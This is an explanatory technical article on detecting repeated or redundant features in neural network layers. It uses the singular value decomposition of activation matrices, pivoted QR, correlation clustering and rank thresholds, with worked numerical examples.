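# Detecting Repeated Features in Neural Networks with the Singular Value Decomposition of Layer Activations

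## What does it mean for a network to contain the same feature twice?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs are good. Nobody decides in advance what each part of the network will compute, so a trained network can compute the same thing in several places. For instance, two parts of an image classifier may both respond to the same vertical edge when one would have been enough.

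One way to look for repeated features is to run the network on many inputs, record one layer's outputs in a table, and use the singular value decomposition (SVD) to find how many of the table's columns are linear combinations of the others. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but interpreting the result takes longer, partly because "the same feature" has at least five meanings and the SVD detects repeats in only some of these senses.

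### What goes into the table

Networks process their input in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …) from the layer before it, and each of the layer's units turns that list into one new number, in two steps. Unit j first multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant, the bias. This gives its pre-activation:

z_j = w_j1·x₁ + w_j2·x₂ + … + b_j

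The unit then applies a fixed function σ, the nonlinearity, and the result h_j = σ(z_j) is its activation. Two common nonlinearities are:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Tanh squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute only what a single weighted sum can.

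The activations of one layer become the incoming numbers of the next. For a network with a single layer between input and output, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the whole function as

f(x) = a₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …

where w_j·x is shorthand for the weighted sum and a_j holds the outgoing weights of unit j. What a unit computes depends on w_j and b_j. What the rest of the network does with it depends on a_j. It is easy to run these together when talking about redundancy, and they come apart quite often.

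Convolutional layers need one more convention, because each channel slides one small set of weights across the image and produces a grid of activations. In *Frivolous Units* (2021), Casper, Boix and colleagues treated each channel as one unit and each grid position as a further example for that unit, so 100 images and an 8-by-8 grid would give 6,400 examples. They reasoned that shifting the image can produce the same activity at a different position. This choice also keeps the calculation manageable.

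The recording itself is simple. Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, runs a trained network over a set of sample inputs and stores every unit's pre-activation and activation on each one. Arranging the activations with one row per input and one column per unit gives the activation matrix, H. (Some papers, including the one by Theiss and colleagues, swap the rows and columns, which changes nothing of substance.)

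Here is a tiny example. A layer receives two numbers and has four ReLU units with zero bias: A computes ReLU(x₁), B computes ReLU(2x₁), C computes ReLU(x₂), and D computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Four inputs give this H:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

### Features and units

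A feature is a property of the input that the network computes, such as the presence of an edge or whether a noun is plural. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines a feature more strictly as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on what the network does about that concept. This structure is often a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of units. H contains only recorded activations, so analyzing H alone cannot establish the causal effect, which depends on what later layers do with a pattern.

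Some units come close to representing a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. One reason is that a network can pack more features into a layer than the layer has units. Units can also be polysemantic without this crowding. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that features can be at right angles to one another, with no interference, and still not line up with the units.

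Suppose p and q are two unrelated features, one unit computes p + q, and another computes p − q. Both units respond to both features, but the layer contains no repeats because its two units carry two independent patterns. The next layer can recover p by adding the two activations and halving the result. If a third unit computes p by itself, the layer contains p twice, once spread over the first two units and once in the third. No two of the three units are copies of each other, so comparing units in pairs to look for a match would miss the repeat.

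Units are still a reasonable place to start. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that units in the fully connected layers of language models give as sparse a description of the model's computation as the main alternative, the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary.

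### Five things that go by the name of redundancy

The simplest case is an exact duplicate, a unit whose activation is a constant multiple of another unit's on every input. B is an exact duplicate of A because ReLU(2x₁) is always twice ReLU(x₁). More generally, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by the same positive number gives a duplicate. This doesn't work for tanh, because tanh(2z) is not 2·tanh(z), but reversing the signs of the incoming weights and bias does, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Theiss and colleagues show that rescaling ReLU units, flipping the signs of tanh units or adding duplicates doesn't change the function a network computes, as long as the outgoing weights change to match.

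A near-duplicate is almost proportional to another unit, as ReLU(x₁ + 0.01x₂) is to ReLU(x₁) on inputs of ordinary size. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found that when the last hidden layer of a convolutional image network was wide enough, its units tended to split into groups that carried identical information and differed only by independent noise. It seems about right to think of the units in each of these groups as exact duplicates with a little error added.

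Two units with nearly identical activations do not always represent the same feature. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes pairs of units whose incoming weights move closer together during training while their outgoing weights grow apart. If the gap between the incoming weights is 2ε, the gap between the outgoing weights is proportional to 1/ε. The two activations become nearly identical, but the network multiplies their small difference by a large number, so the difference still has a real effect on the output.

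A unit is linearly redundant if its activation on the dataset is a linear combination of other units' activations. Casper and colleagues use "redundant" in this sense. In the table, D is linearly redundant because it equals A + C in every row. This depends on the dataset, because D equals A + C only when x₁ and x₂ do not have opposite signs. On the input (1, −3), for example, A + C is 1 and D is 0.

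Two units can also carry the same information when their relationship is nonlinear. For example, you can calculate tanh(3x₁) from the exact value of tanh(x₁), and vice versa. But when x₁ is 0.5, 1 and 2, the first unit gives 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96, while the second gives 0.91, 1.00 and 1.00, so neither is a multiple of the other and a linear method counts two patterns. Whether to count them as one feature or two depends on the purpose, because the second unit is closer to an on/off switch, which a later layer might well need.

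Finally, a unit is prunable if deleting it, with nothing else adjusted, does not noticeably change the network's output. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero is prunable whatever it computes. An exact duplicate may not be prunable, because if the next layer uses both A and B, deleting B changes the result unless A's outgoing weights are adjusted to compensate. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction between inactive units, which can be removed without further changes, and redundant units, which need compensation in the next layer.

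### Why anyone looks for repeats

The main worry is that a copy can hide a feature's importance from other tools. If two units both compute φ and have outgoing weights v₁ and v₂, their joint contribution is

v₁φ + v₂φ = (v₁ + v₂)φ

and so, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes, nothing about the network's function fixes how the total divides between them. Weights of ½ and ½ give the same output as 1 and 0, or as 101 and −100. A method that scores units one at a time would rate the same unit as moderately important, essential or harmful, depending on a split that has no effect on anything.

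Deleting units one at a time, known as ablation, makes two units both look dispensable when either would be enough, because removing only one has no effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats this as causal overdetermination, in which both causes contribute but the outcome would be the same without one of them.

Real language models contain something like repeated features. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six units in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing all six drastically changed the model's next-word predictions. The median KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match, was 4.99. Removing six random units left most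 predictions nearly unchanged. However, the six units are in six different layers, so the activation matrix of any one layer would contain at most one of them, and an SVD of that matrix would not reveal the overlap.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested the point more exhaustively on three small language models, using two-step questions such as one about *The Lion King* with Simba as the intermediate step and Scar as the answer. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 units and overwrote the activations of every possible subset, 4,096 in all, with values from the simpler first-step question. Overwriting all 12 switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no units in common could each cause the switch alone. An experimenter who had found only one of these subsets might have mistaken it for the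 only mechanism.

A weak ablation effect is still poor evidence of a copy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that an apparent backup is often a counterweight rather than a copy. It was already opposing the deleted component, and its opposition shrinks when that component's signal disappears. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) makes the more general point that a component's causal importance depends on what else remains available. This is a good reason to want a test for repeated features that doesn't rely on deleting components.

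Repeats also give researchers more parts to interpret. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that parameters which could change without affecting the output obscure the structure researchers are trying to find, and it identifies linear dependence between activations as one source of this problem. Repeats can also distort comparisons between networks. A common way of describing what a layer represents is to measure how similarly it responds to the two inputs in each pair. Copying or rescaling a unit gives its feature more weight in this measure without changing the function the network computes. Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity.

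Finding repeated features is also useful for engineering, because a smaller network could do without the repeated computation, which would save memory and time. Wang is interested partly in this kind of compression and partly in what makes a unit removable, since small weights and weak activations don't reliably show which units can be removed.

### The question behind the SVD check

The four units in the table above show two independent patterns on these inputs. Columns A and C are enough to rebuild the others, because B = 2A and D = A + C. Casper and colleagues define the number of non-redundant units as the rank of the activation matrix, which is the largest number of linearly independent columns.

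The combinations 2A − B and A + C − D are zero in every row. The weights in each combination form a null vector, which is a set of weights whose weighted sum of activations is zero on every input. Each independent null vector lowers the count by one.

The count depends on both the layer and the inputs. Adding the input (1, −3) to the table gives a new row of 1, 2, 0, 0. B is still twice A, as it must be, but D no longer equals A + C, so the count rises to three. In real networks, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, recorded activations never cancel exactly. Some combinations come out very small instead of zero, and whoever runs the check has to choose a threshold below which they count as zero.

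## How does the singular value decomposition reveal a repeated feature?

With only four units, null vectors such as 2A − B are easy to spot. A layer of 500 units has 124,750 pairs, and far more groups of three or four, so checking them one at a time is impractical. A single SVD finds all the weightings that cancel, although working out which units are responsible takes a little more work.

### The decomposition

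Suppose H covers N inputs and m units, with at least as many inputs as units. The SVD writes it as a product of three matrices:

H = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are sets of weights on the units, v₁ to v_m. Each has length 1, meaning that its squared weights add up to 1, and any two are at right angles. Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_m ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The columns of U are patterns across the inputs, also of length 1 and at right angles. The pieces fit together like this:

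Hvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ

If you weight the units' activations by vᵢ and add them up on each input, you get the pattern uᵢ multiplied by σᵢ. If σᵢ is zero, vᵢ is a null vector.

One way to calculate all this goes through HᵀH, which has one row and one column per unit. Its entry for units j and k is the product of their activations, summed over the inputs, so it is large when both units are strongly active on the same inputs. Santos, Barreto and Medeiros, in *Estimating the Number of Hidden Neurons of the MLP*, derive the singular values from this matrix. The vᵢ are its eigenvectors, which are the directions that it stretches without turning, and the amounts of stretch (the eigenvalues) are the squared singular values, because

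‖Hvᵢ‖² = vᵢᵀHᵀHvᵢ = σᵢ²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. Of all the weightings of length 1, v₁ gives the longest sum and v_m gives the shortest. The fixed length matters, since without it you could always get zero by setting every weight to zero.

Small singular values also show how close a matrix is to having a lower rank. Damle, Glas and colleagues (2024), in *How to reveal the rank of a matrix?*, quote the Eckart–Young theorem, by which σₖ₊₁ is the size of the smallest change to a matrix that would reduce its rank to k, where the size of a change is its largest singular value. They also point out that the exact rank is rarely interesting in practice, because rounding the entries on a computer can give full rank to a matrix that should have low rank. People therefore use the numerical rank, which is the number of singular values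 above a chosen threshold.

### A worked example

Take four inputs and three units. Units a and b both have activations (1, 1, 0, 0), and unit c has (0, 0, 1, 1). Then HᵀH is:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Its eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 0, so the singular values are 2, √2 and 0. The direction for the singular value 2 is (1, 1, 0)/√2, the pattern that a and b share. The direction for √2 is (0, 0, 1), which is c alone. The null vector is (1, −1, 0)/√2, which means that a − b = 0.

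The copy adds a zero singular value and raises the singular value of the feature it repeats from √2, the value for a without b, to 2. In general, r identical copies multiply a feature's singular value by √r.

If b is twice a, the singular values become √10, √2 and 0, and the null vector becomes (2, −1, 0)/√5. Its entries now also give the scale factor, because 2a − b = 0.

For a near-duplicate, let b be (1.1, 0.9, 0, 0). The singular values are then about 2.00, 1.41 and 0.10, and the direction for the smallest is still very close to (1, −1, 0)/√2. The smallest value is about the length of a − b, 0.14, divided by √2, because the weights (1, −1, 0) are scaled to length 1.

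### A zero is not always a copy

If we replace b with a unit whose activation is a + c = (1, 1, 1, 1), the singular values for a, c and a + c are √6, √2 and 0. There is still one zero, but no two units are copies. The null vector is (1, 1, −1)/√3, which has a nonzero entry for each of the three units. A zero singular value shows that at least one unit is linearly redundant on these inputs, and the null vector shows which units are involved.

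Looking at the null vector isn't always enough either. Suppose the layer has two copies of a and two copies of c. There are two zeros, and the obvious null vectors are (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. But when several singular values are equal, the SVD may return any set of right-angled directions that spans the same space. It may well return

(1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

These are correct null vectors, but each one gives all four units weights of equal magnitude, so they look like two relationships among four units rather than two pairs of copies. The number of zero singular values still matches the number of redundant units, but the vectors don't show which units are copies of each other.

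A quick partial fix is to put the null vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V₀ and calculate V₀V₀ᵀ, which is the same whichever set the software returned. In this example, its entry is −½ for the two copies of a, −½ for the two copies of c, and 0 for any a with any c, which identifies the pairs again. A zero on the diagonal means that the corresponding unit takes part in no dependency. The matrix gets hard to read when many dependencies overlap, as when one unit is a sum of ten others that have copies of their own.

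### Pivoted QR: choosing which units to keep

Pivoted QR decomposition works on the units themselves instead of on mixtures of them. The usual version, by Businger and Golub, is the one built into MATLAB's qr function, according to *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026). It goes like this:

1. Pick the longest column of H.
2. From every other column, subtract whatever part of it is a multiple of the picked column, leaving the part at right angles.
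3. Pick the column with the most left over, and subtract again.
4. Stop when what is left of every remaining column is shorter than a threshold.

The result has the form HP = QR. P puts the columns of H in the order they were picked, Q contains the perpendicular directions, and R is a triangular matrix whose diagonal gives the length remaining in each column when it was picked. The unpicked columns are exactly or nearly combinations of the picked ones, and R also supplies the coefficients. *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this factorization to build an interpolative decomposition from a chosen subset of the matrix's own columns.

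On the layer with two copies each of a and c, pivoted QR chooses one a and one c, after which nothing remains, and expresses each leftover unit as 1 times the chosen unit it duplicates. On the layer with a, c and a + c, it chooses a + c first because that column is the longest. What remains of a and of c is then equally long, so it can choose either. If it chooses a, it leaves out c, because c = (a + c) − a. Someone who saw only the list of leftover units might conclude that c was the redundant one, though any two of the three would be enough. Pivoted QR gives one sufficient set of units, and which set it gives depends partly on its rule of choosing long columns first.

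The greedy method can also choose poorly. Damle and colleagues describe the Kahan matrices, a family on which it keeps columns that span an exponentially smaller volume than another set of the same size, so the kept columns are themselves close to dependent. This seems to be rare. They used the method to pick 20 columns from each of 10,000 random 50-by-50 matrices, and never found a case where swapping one column would have increased the volume by more than a factor of √2. A stronger version by Gu and Eisenstat gives a guarantee by swapping columns whenever this increases the volume enough, and in their tests it took at most about twice as long.

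*LinDeps* (Henry, Deliège and colleagues, 2025) shrinks convolutional networks, starting by applying pivoted QR to their recorded activations. It treats a channel as dependent when its diagonal entry in R is less than τ times the largest diagonal entry. Setting τ to zero should pick out exact dependencies, but in practice it keeps tiny diagonal values that are numerically unstable, so the paper uses 10⁻⁶.

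### Null vectors with few units

Another approach is to look for null vectors that involve as few units as possible, since a null vector with only two non-zero weights identifies a pair of copies. Gottlieb and Neylon (2010) define the task in *Matrix sparsification and the sparse null space problem* as finding a complete set of independent null vectors with the fewest non-zero entries in total. They mention a similar application, finding relationships among small numbers of stock prices.

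The yes-or-no version of the problem is NP-complete, and Gottlieb and Neylon prove that even getting close to the best answer is hard in general, under a standard assumption about complexity. In practice, people therefore rely on heuristics. Ordinary elimination, the method taught at school for solving simultaneous equations, already helps a lot. For example, it can separate the mixed null vectors from above, written here without the factors of 1/2. Subtracting (1, −1, 1, −1) from (1, −1, −1, 1) gives (0, 0, −2, 2), and adding half of that to (1, −1, 1, −1) gives (1, −1, 0, 0), so each of the two new vectors identifies one pair.

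For a layer of m units with r independent null vectors, elimination leaves at most m − r + 1 non-zero weights in each vector. Pivoted QR gives the same bound because it expresses each leftover unit as a linear combination of the m − r units it kept. In a layer of 500 units with 20 dependencies, this still allows 481 non-zero weights per null vector, so a relationship among only a few units can be hard to see among the many weights.

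You can also predict each unit from all the others. *Exploiting Non-Linear Redundancy for Neural Model Compression* (2020) does this with least squares, without letting any unit predict itself. A penalty on the number or size of the weights would favor relationships among few units. This approach finds both members of every pair. If a layer has two copies each of a and c, it predicts all four units perfectly, but removing all four would lose both features.

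### Pairwise correlation and clustering

To find only copies, one can compare units in pairs. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) calculate the correlation r between every two units of a language model and define the distance between them as 1 − |r|. They start with each unit in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their units, until that distance reaches a cut-off. A practical advantage of this method is that it can compare units in different layers, and they use it to compare all 9,984 units of the language model BERT.

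Correlation handles the simple cases well: it is 1 for a and 2a, and 0.99 for a and (1.1, 0.9, 0, 0). But it is −1 for a and c, because c is 0 wherever a is 1 and 1 wherever a is 0, so this rule would put a and c in the same cluster at distance zero. That is a mistake only if "on for the first two inputs" and "off for the first two inputs" are different features.

Clustering works less well when one unit is the sum of others. Suppose two uncorrelated units compute p = (1, 1, 0, 0) and q = (1, 0, 1, 0), and a third computes p + q. The SVD gives a zero singular value, but the correlation of p + q with either part is only 0.71, a distance of 0.29. Clustering therefore finds nothing with a cut-off of 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.3, which Dalvi and colleagues use to look at the most redundant units, it merges p + q with one of its two parts, chosen arbitrarily, and leaves out the other. Longer sums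 are harder to detect this way, because a sum of k uncorrelated units of equal strength has a correlation of only 1/√k with each of them, or 0.32 for ten units.

It makes sense to use both the SVD and the correlations. If the SVD detects a dependency that the correlations miss, the dependency probably involves a combination of several units.

### Choices that change the answer

Centring subtracts each unit's average activation from its column, which reveals copies that differ by a constant. The logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an older nonlinearity, easily produces such copies. Because s(−z) = 1 − s(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias gives an upside-down copy shifted by 1. The two columns are linearly independent until centring makes one exactly minus the other. It is reasonable to count this as a repeat, because the next layer's bias could absorb the constant.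 In the worked example, c = 1 − a, so centring reduces a, b and c to one pattern, with singular values √3, 0 and 0.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes centring as common practice in both neuroscience and machine learning. Centring can change results on real data, but perhaps not by much. Santos and colleagues counted the important directions in the hidden layers of small networks on five datasets, using both the SVD of the raw outputs and principal component analysis, which in effect centres the outputs because it works from covariances. The two counts agreed on four datasets. On the fifth, about breast cancer, the SVD gave four directions and principal component analysis gave three.

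The scale of each unit also affects the singular values. Multiplying one column of H by 0.01 leaves the rank unchanged, but can give an independent unit a tiny singular value. Two columns a and 0.01c give 1.41 and 0.014, and the second value looks like a sign of a near-duplicate, even though its singular vector has all its weight on one unit. In a ReLU network, scale is also partly arbitrary, because a unit can be rescaled without changing the network's function. Wang therefore standardizes each unit's responses before comparing them, so that the comparison mainly reflects the shape of the response. The singular values are easier to interpret when all columns have length 1. Two such columns with dot product r have singular values √(1 + r) and √(1 − r), so a smaller singular value of 0.1 corresponds to r = 0.99, and 0.32 to r = 0.9. However, standardizing also magnifies units that hardly respond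 to anything.

The number of inputs puts a ceiling on the rank. A layer with 500 units recorded on 100 inputs has at least 400 independent null vectors no matter what the units compute, and nearly all of them would disappear with more data. Chun and colleagues show that the problem goes further than this hard limit. They study the participation ratio, a soft count of dimensions defined as (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ = σᵢ². For P inputs and Q units, they find that the measured value is roughly given by

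1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

With a true dimension of 100, 500 units and 200 inputs, the measured dimension would be about 59. With 10,000 inputs, it would be about 83. The remaining gap comes from treating the 500 units as a sample from a larger population, as a neuroscientist has to. Someone who has recorded the whole layer and only wants to know about that layer can ignore this gap. In convolutional layers, neighboring grid positions in one image tend to be similar, so 6,400 rows from 100 images provide less information than 6,400 rows from separate images.

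A dead unit, whose activation is zero on every input, produces a zero singular value even when the layer has no repeated feature. Its null vector has a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 elsewhere, but the SVD can mix this vector with other null vectors, so it is best to remove dead units first. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does so and also sets aside units that are active on every input, because its method compares only the on/off patterns of units. The SVD does not require removing these always-active units, since their activations still vary. They are still worth checking, because an always-active ReLU unit returns its pre-activation unchanged, and at most d + 1 such units can be linearly independent in a layer with d inputs. Having many of them may just mean that the sample of inputs is not varied enough.

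### Where to draw the line

Suppose a layer of eight units, recorded on 800 inputs, has these singular values:

100, 50, 20, 3.5, 2.9, 2.8, 2.7, 10⁻¹⁴

Common rules for counting the independent patterns give answers from 2 to 7:

| Rule | What it counts here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding error | values above 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 |
| 1% of the largest | values above 1 | 7 |
| 5% of the largest | values above 5 | 3 |
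| 95% of the variance | the first two reach 96.6% | 2 |
| 99.9% of the variance | the first six reach 99.94% | 6 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | all, weighted by size | 3.3 |
| Edge of the noise | values above 3.11 | 4 |
| Best cut-off for removing noise | values above 4.06 | 3 |

The rounding-error rule is the default in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. It multiplies the largest singular value by the larger dimension of the matrix and by the precision of the number format, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 64-bit numbers. An earlier version of NumPy left out the matrix dimension and sometimes failed to detect dependent columns. In *Matrix rank default tolerance*, Brett (2012) made random 40-by-10 matrices, set the first column equal to the sum of the second and third, and still got full rank about 8% of the time.

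This default covers only errors from the SVD calculation, and NumPy's documentation recommends a looser tolerance if the data contain larger errors. Activations usually do, because many networks run in 32-bit arithmetic or less, where rounding errors are around 10⁻⁷ of the values or larger. Converting the activations to 64-bit numbers afterwards doesn't remove those errors, so the 64-bit default can miss an exact dependency.

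A looser relative tolerance allows for this and can also catch near-duplicates, but no value for it is a natural choice. In the example, raising it from 1% to 5% changes the answer from 7 to 3. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Refining the Structure of Neural Networks Using Matrix Conditioning*, use the same kind of rule on weight matrices, discarding one unit for each singular value below a chosen fraction of the largest.

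The share-of-variance rule keeps the first q directions, where q is the smallest number for which their squared singular values add up to at least a chosen share of the total. Santos and colleagues use 95%. The rule is reasonable for summarizing data but poor for finding repeats, because copies inflate the share of the feature they repeat. Suppose a layer has one feature in 50 units and two other features in one unit each, all uncorrelated and equally strong. The squared singular values are in the ratio 50 : 1 : 1, so the first direction has 96% of the total, and the rule keeps only that direction even though the layer has three features.

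Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, avoid a cut-off altogether. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get proportions pᵢ, and define

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum is the entropy of the proportions, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The effective rank is between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it equals the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero singular values are the same. In the worked example with a, its copy and c, it is 1.97. Because it changes smoothly, it is useful for tracking a layer during training. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, reports the effective rank of the centred activation matrix along with the fraction of dead units and the average correlation between units. But a low effective rank isn't evidence of copies, because two completely independent units have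 an effective rank of 1.36 if one is ten times as strong as the other.

The last two rules come from the theory of random matrices. Suppose H is a matrix of low rank plus independent random noise of standard deviation s in every entry. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, explain that the noise then produces a band of singular values whose upper edge is at about

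(1 + √(m/N)) · s · √N

which for eight units, 800 inputs and s = 0.1 is 3.11. This is also roughly where a plot of the singular values has its "elbow", the bend that people often look for by eye. Gavish and Donoho prove that a somewhat higher cut-off is better for recovering the low-rank matrix, since a direction just above the edge is mostly noise. For a square matrix it is (4/√3) · s · √N, or about 2.31 · s · √N, where the edge would be at 2 · s · √N. If s is unknown, they use a multiple of the median singular value instead, which here gives about 4.6 and also a count of 3.

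A trained network normally gives the same activations for the same input, so it is not obvious what the noise would be. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) applies a similar edge to weight matrices, but as a rough diagnostic and not as proof that everything below the edge is noise. In the example, independent noise with s = 0.1 would push all the small singular values to around 2.5 to 3.1, so a value of 10⁻¹⁴ doesn't fit the noise model. It almost certainly comes from an exact dependency, and a rule that groups it with 2.7 and 2.8 discards the clearest evidence of a repeat in the spectrum.

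The rounding-error rule, calculated at the network's numerical precision, is therefore the right one for detecting exact repeats. Detecting near-duplicates requires some relative tolerance. The other rules mostly estimate how many directions account for most of the variation, which does not show whether the network uses the remaining directions.

### Running the check

Here is a procedure that puts these pieces together:

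1. Switch off anything random in the network, such as dropout, and record the layer on several times as many inputs as it has units. Record a second set of inputs for later.
2. Count the dead units and remove them.
3. Centre the columns if shifted copies should count as repeats, then divide each column by its length.
4. Calculate the SVD and count the singular values below the threshold. Do the same with half of the inputs. If the count is clearly lower with all of them, there are still too few inputs.
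5. Run pivoted QR and write each leftover unit as a combination of the kept ones. One large coefficient suggests a copy, and several suggest a combination. The pairwise correlations are a useful cross-check.
6. Apply the same combinations, with the same coefficients, to the second set of inputs. An exact duplicate will still match. A coincidence of the first sample usually won't.

If H is too big for memory, you can build up HᵀH a batch at a time, because its size depends only on the number of units. However, this loses precision. The eigenvalues of HᵀH are the squares of the singular values of H, so even in 64-bit arithmetic, a singular value that should be zero may come out as around 10⁻⁸ of the largest one.

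The threshold still needs testing, and the best way to do this is to plant some copies and see if the procedure finds them. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, worked out how to do this for a different purpose, which was to start training a large network from a smaller one that had already learned the task. Their method widens a layer without changing the network's function. To have r units in place of one, give each of them the original's incoming weights and bias, and divide its outgoing weights by r. The total contribution to the next layer is then

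r · (a_j/r) · σ(w_j·x + b_j) = a_j · σ(w_j·x + b_j)

as before. In a convolutional layer, you copy whole channels. If the layer uses batch normalization, which rescales each unit with learned parameters, the copy needs the same parameters as the original or it won't be a copy.

If you plant 20 copies of live units, the network's outputs should stay the same apart from rounding, and the number of zero singular values should rise by exactly 20. Pivoted QR should leave out at least one unit from every group of copies. In a ReLU network, making some copies three times as strong, with outgoing weights a third as large, is a useful check of the scaling.

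You can make near-duplicates by adding a little noise to the copies' incoming weights. Chen and colleagues recommend this when the training method has no randomness to make identical units learn different things. Planting copies with 0.1%, 1% and 10% noise shows how different two units have to be before the procedure stops treating them as repeats, which is a more meaningful way to describe a threshold than "5% of the largest singular value". You can also add a column to H that is the sum of two others. The SVD and pivoted QR should both detect this, but the pairwise comparison probably won't.

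It also helps to test for false positives by shuffling each column of H separately. Each unit keeps the same set of activations, but the activations in a row no longer come from the same input, which destroys nearly all relationships between units. If the procedure still reports many repeats, there are too few inputs or the threshold is too loose.

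## Should one examine the weights, the pre-activations or the activations?

The procedure above uses activations, but you could also run the same calculations on the pre-activations, or ignore the data and compare the units' incoming weights. Comparing weights takes the least compute because it doesn't require running the network. However, the three checks often give different counts for the same layer, and the next layer receives only the activations.

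### Pre-activations have a built-in limit

Suppose a layer has m units and d inputs. Let X hold the layer's inputs, with one row per example, and let W hold the incoming weights, with one row per unit. The matrix of pre-activations is then

Z = XWᵀ + 1bᵀ

where 1 is a column of ones and b contains the biases. Subtracting each column's average removes the biases and leaves

Z_c = X_c Wᵀ

where the subscript c marks a centred matrix. X_c has only d columns, and multiplying it by another matrix can't raise its rank. The rank of Z_c is therefore at most d, however many units the layer has. Without centring, the limit is d + 1.

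If a layer has more units than inputs, its centred pre-activations always have null vectors, even if the weights are random and no two units are alike. The fully connected layers in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, have 3,072 units and take 768 inputs, so their centred pre-activations have at least 2,304 independent null vectors. The first layer of the image network VGG-16 has 64 channels, each of which takes a 3-by-3 patch of pixels in three colors. That makes 27 inputs, so there are at least 37 independent null vectors.

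The nonlinearity can break these dependencies. Take four ReLU units with zero bias that compute ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂):

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Pre-activations | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 0, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The pre-activations have rank 2, with singular values 2, 2, 0 and 0. The activations have rank 4, and all four singular values are 1. The first two units have exactly opposite pre-activations, but they are never active at the same time. The next layer can add their activations to get |x₁|, which no weighted sum of the pre-activations would give it. (In this tiny sample the four activations add up to 1 in every row, so centring them would lower the rank to 3. Adding the input (2, 0) is enough to bring it back to 4.)

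The nonlinearity can also remove differences between units. Suppose two ReLU units have pre-activations x₁ and x₁ + x₂, and the inputs are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, −1). The pre-activations are 1, 2, −1 for the first unit and 1, 2, −2 for the second, which are linearly independent. The activations are 1, 2, 0 for both. So the rank of the pre-activations is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rank of the activations. It mostly measures how many directions of its input a layer responds to, not how many features the layer repeats.

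### When do the weights guarantee a copy?

Two units in the same layer take the same inputs, so if their incoming weights and biases are equal, their activations are equal on every input. With ReLU, two units are also copies if the weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. With tanh, they are also copies if their weights and biases are equal but opposite in sign. Neither rule holds for GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU that are common in language models.

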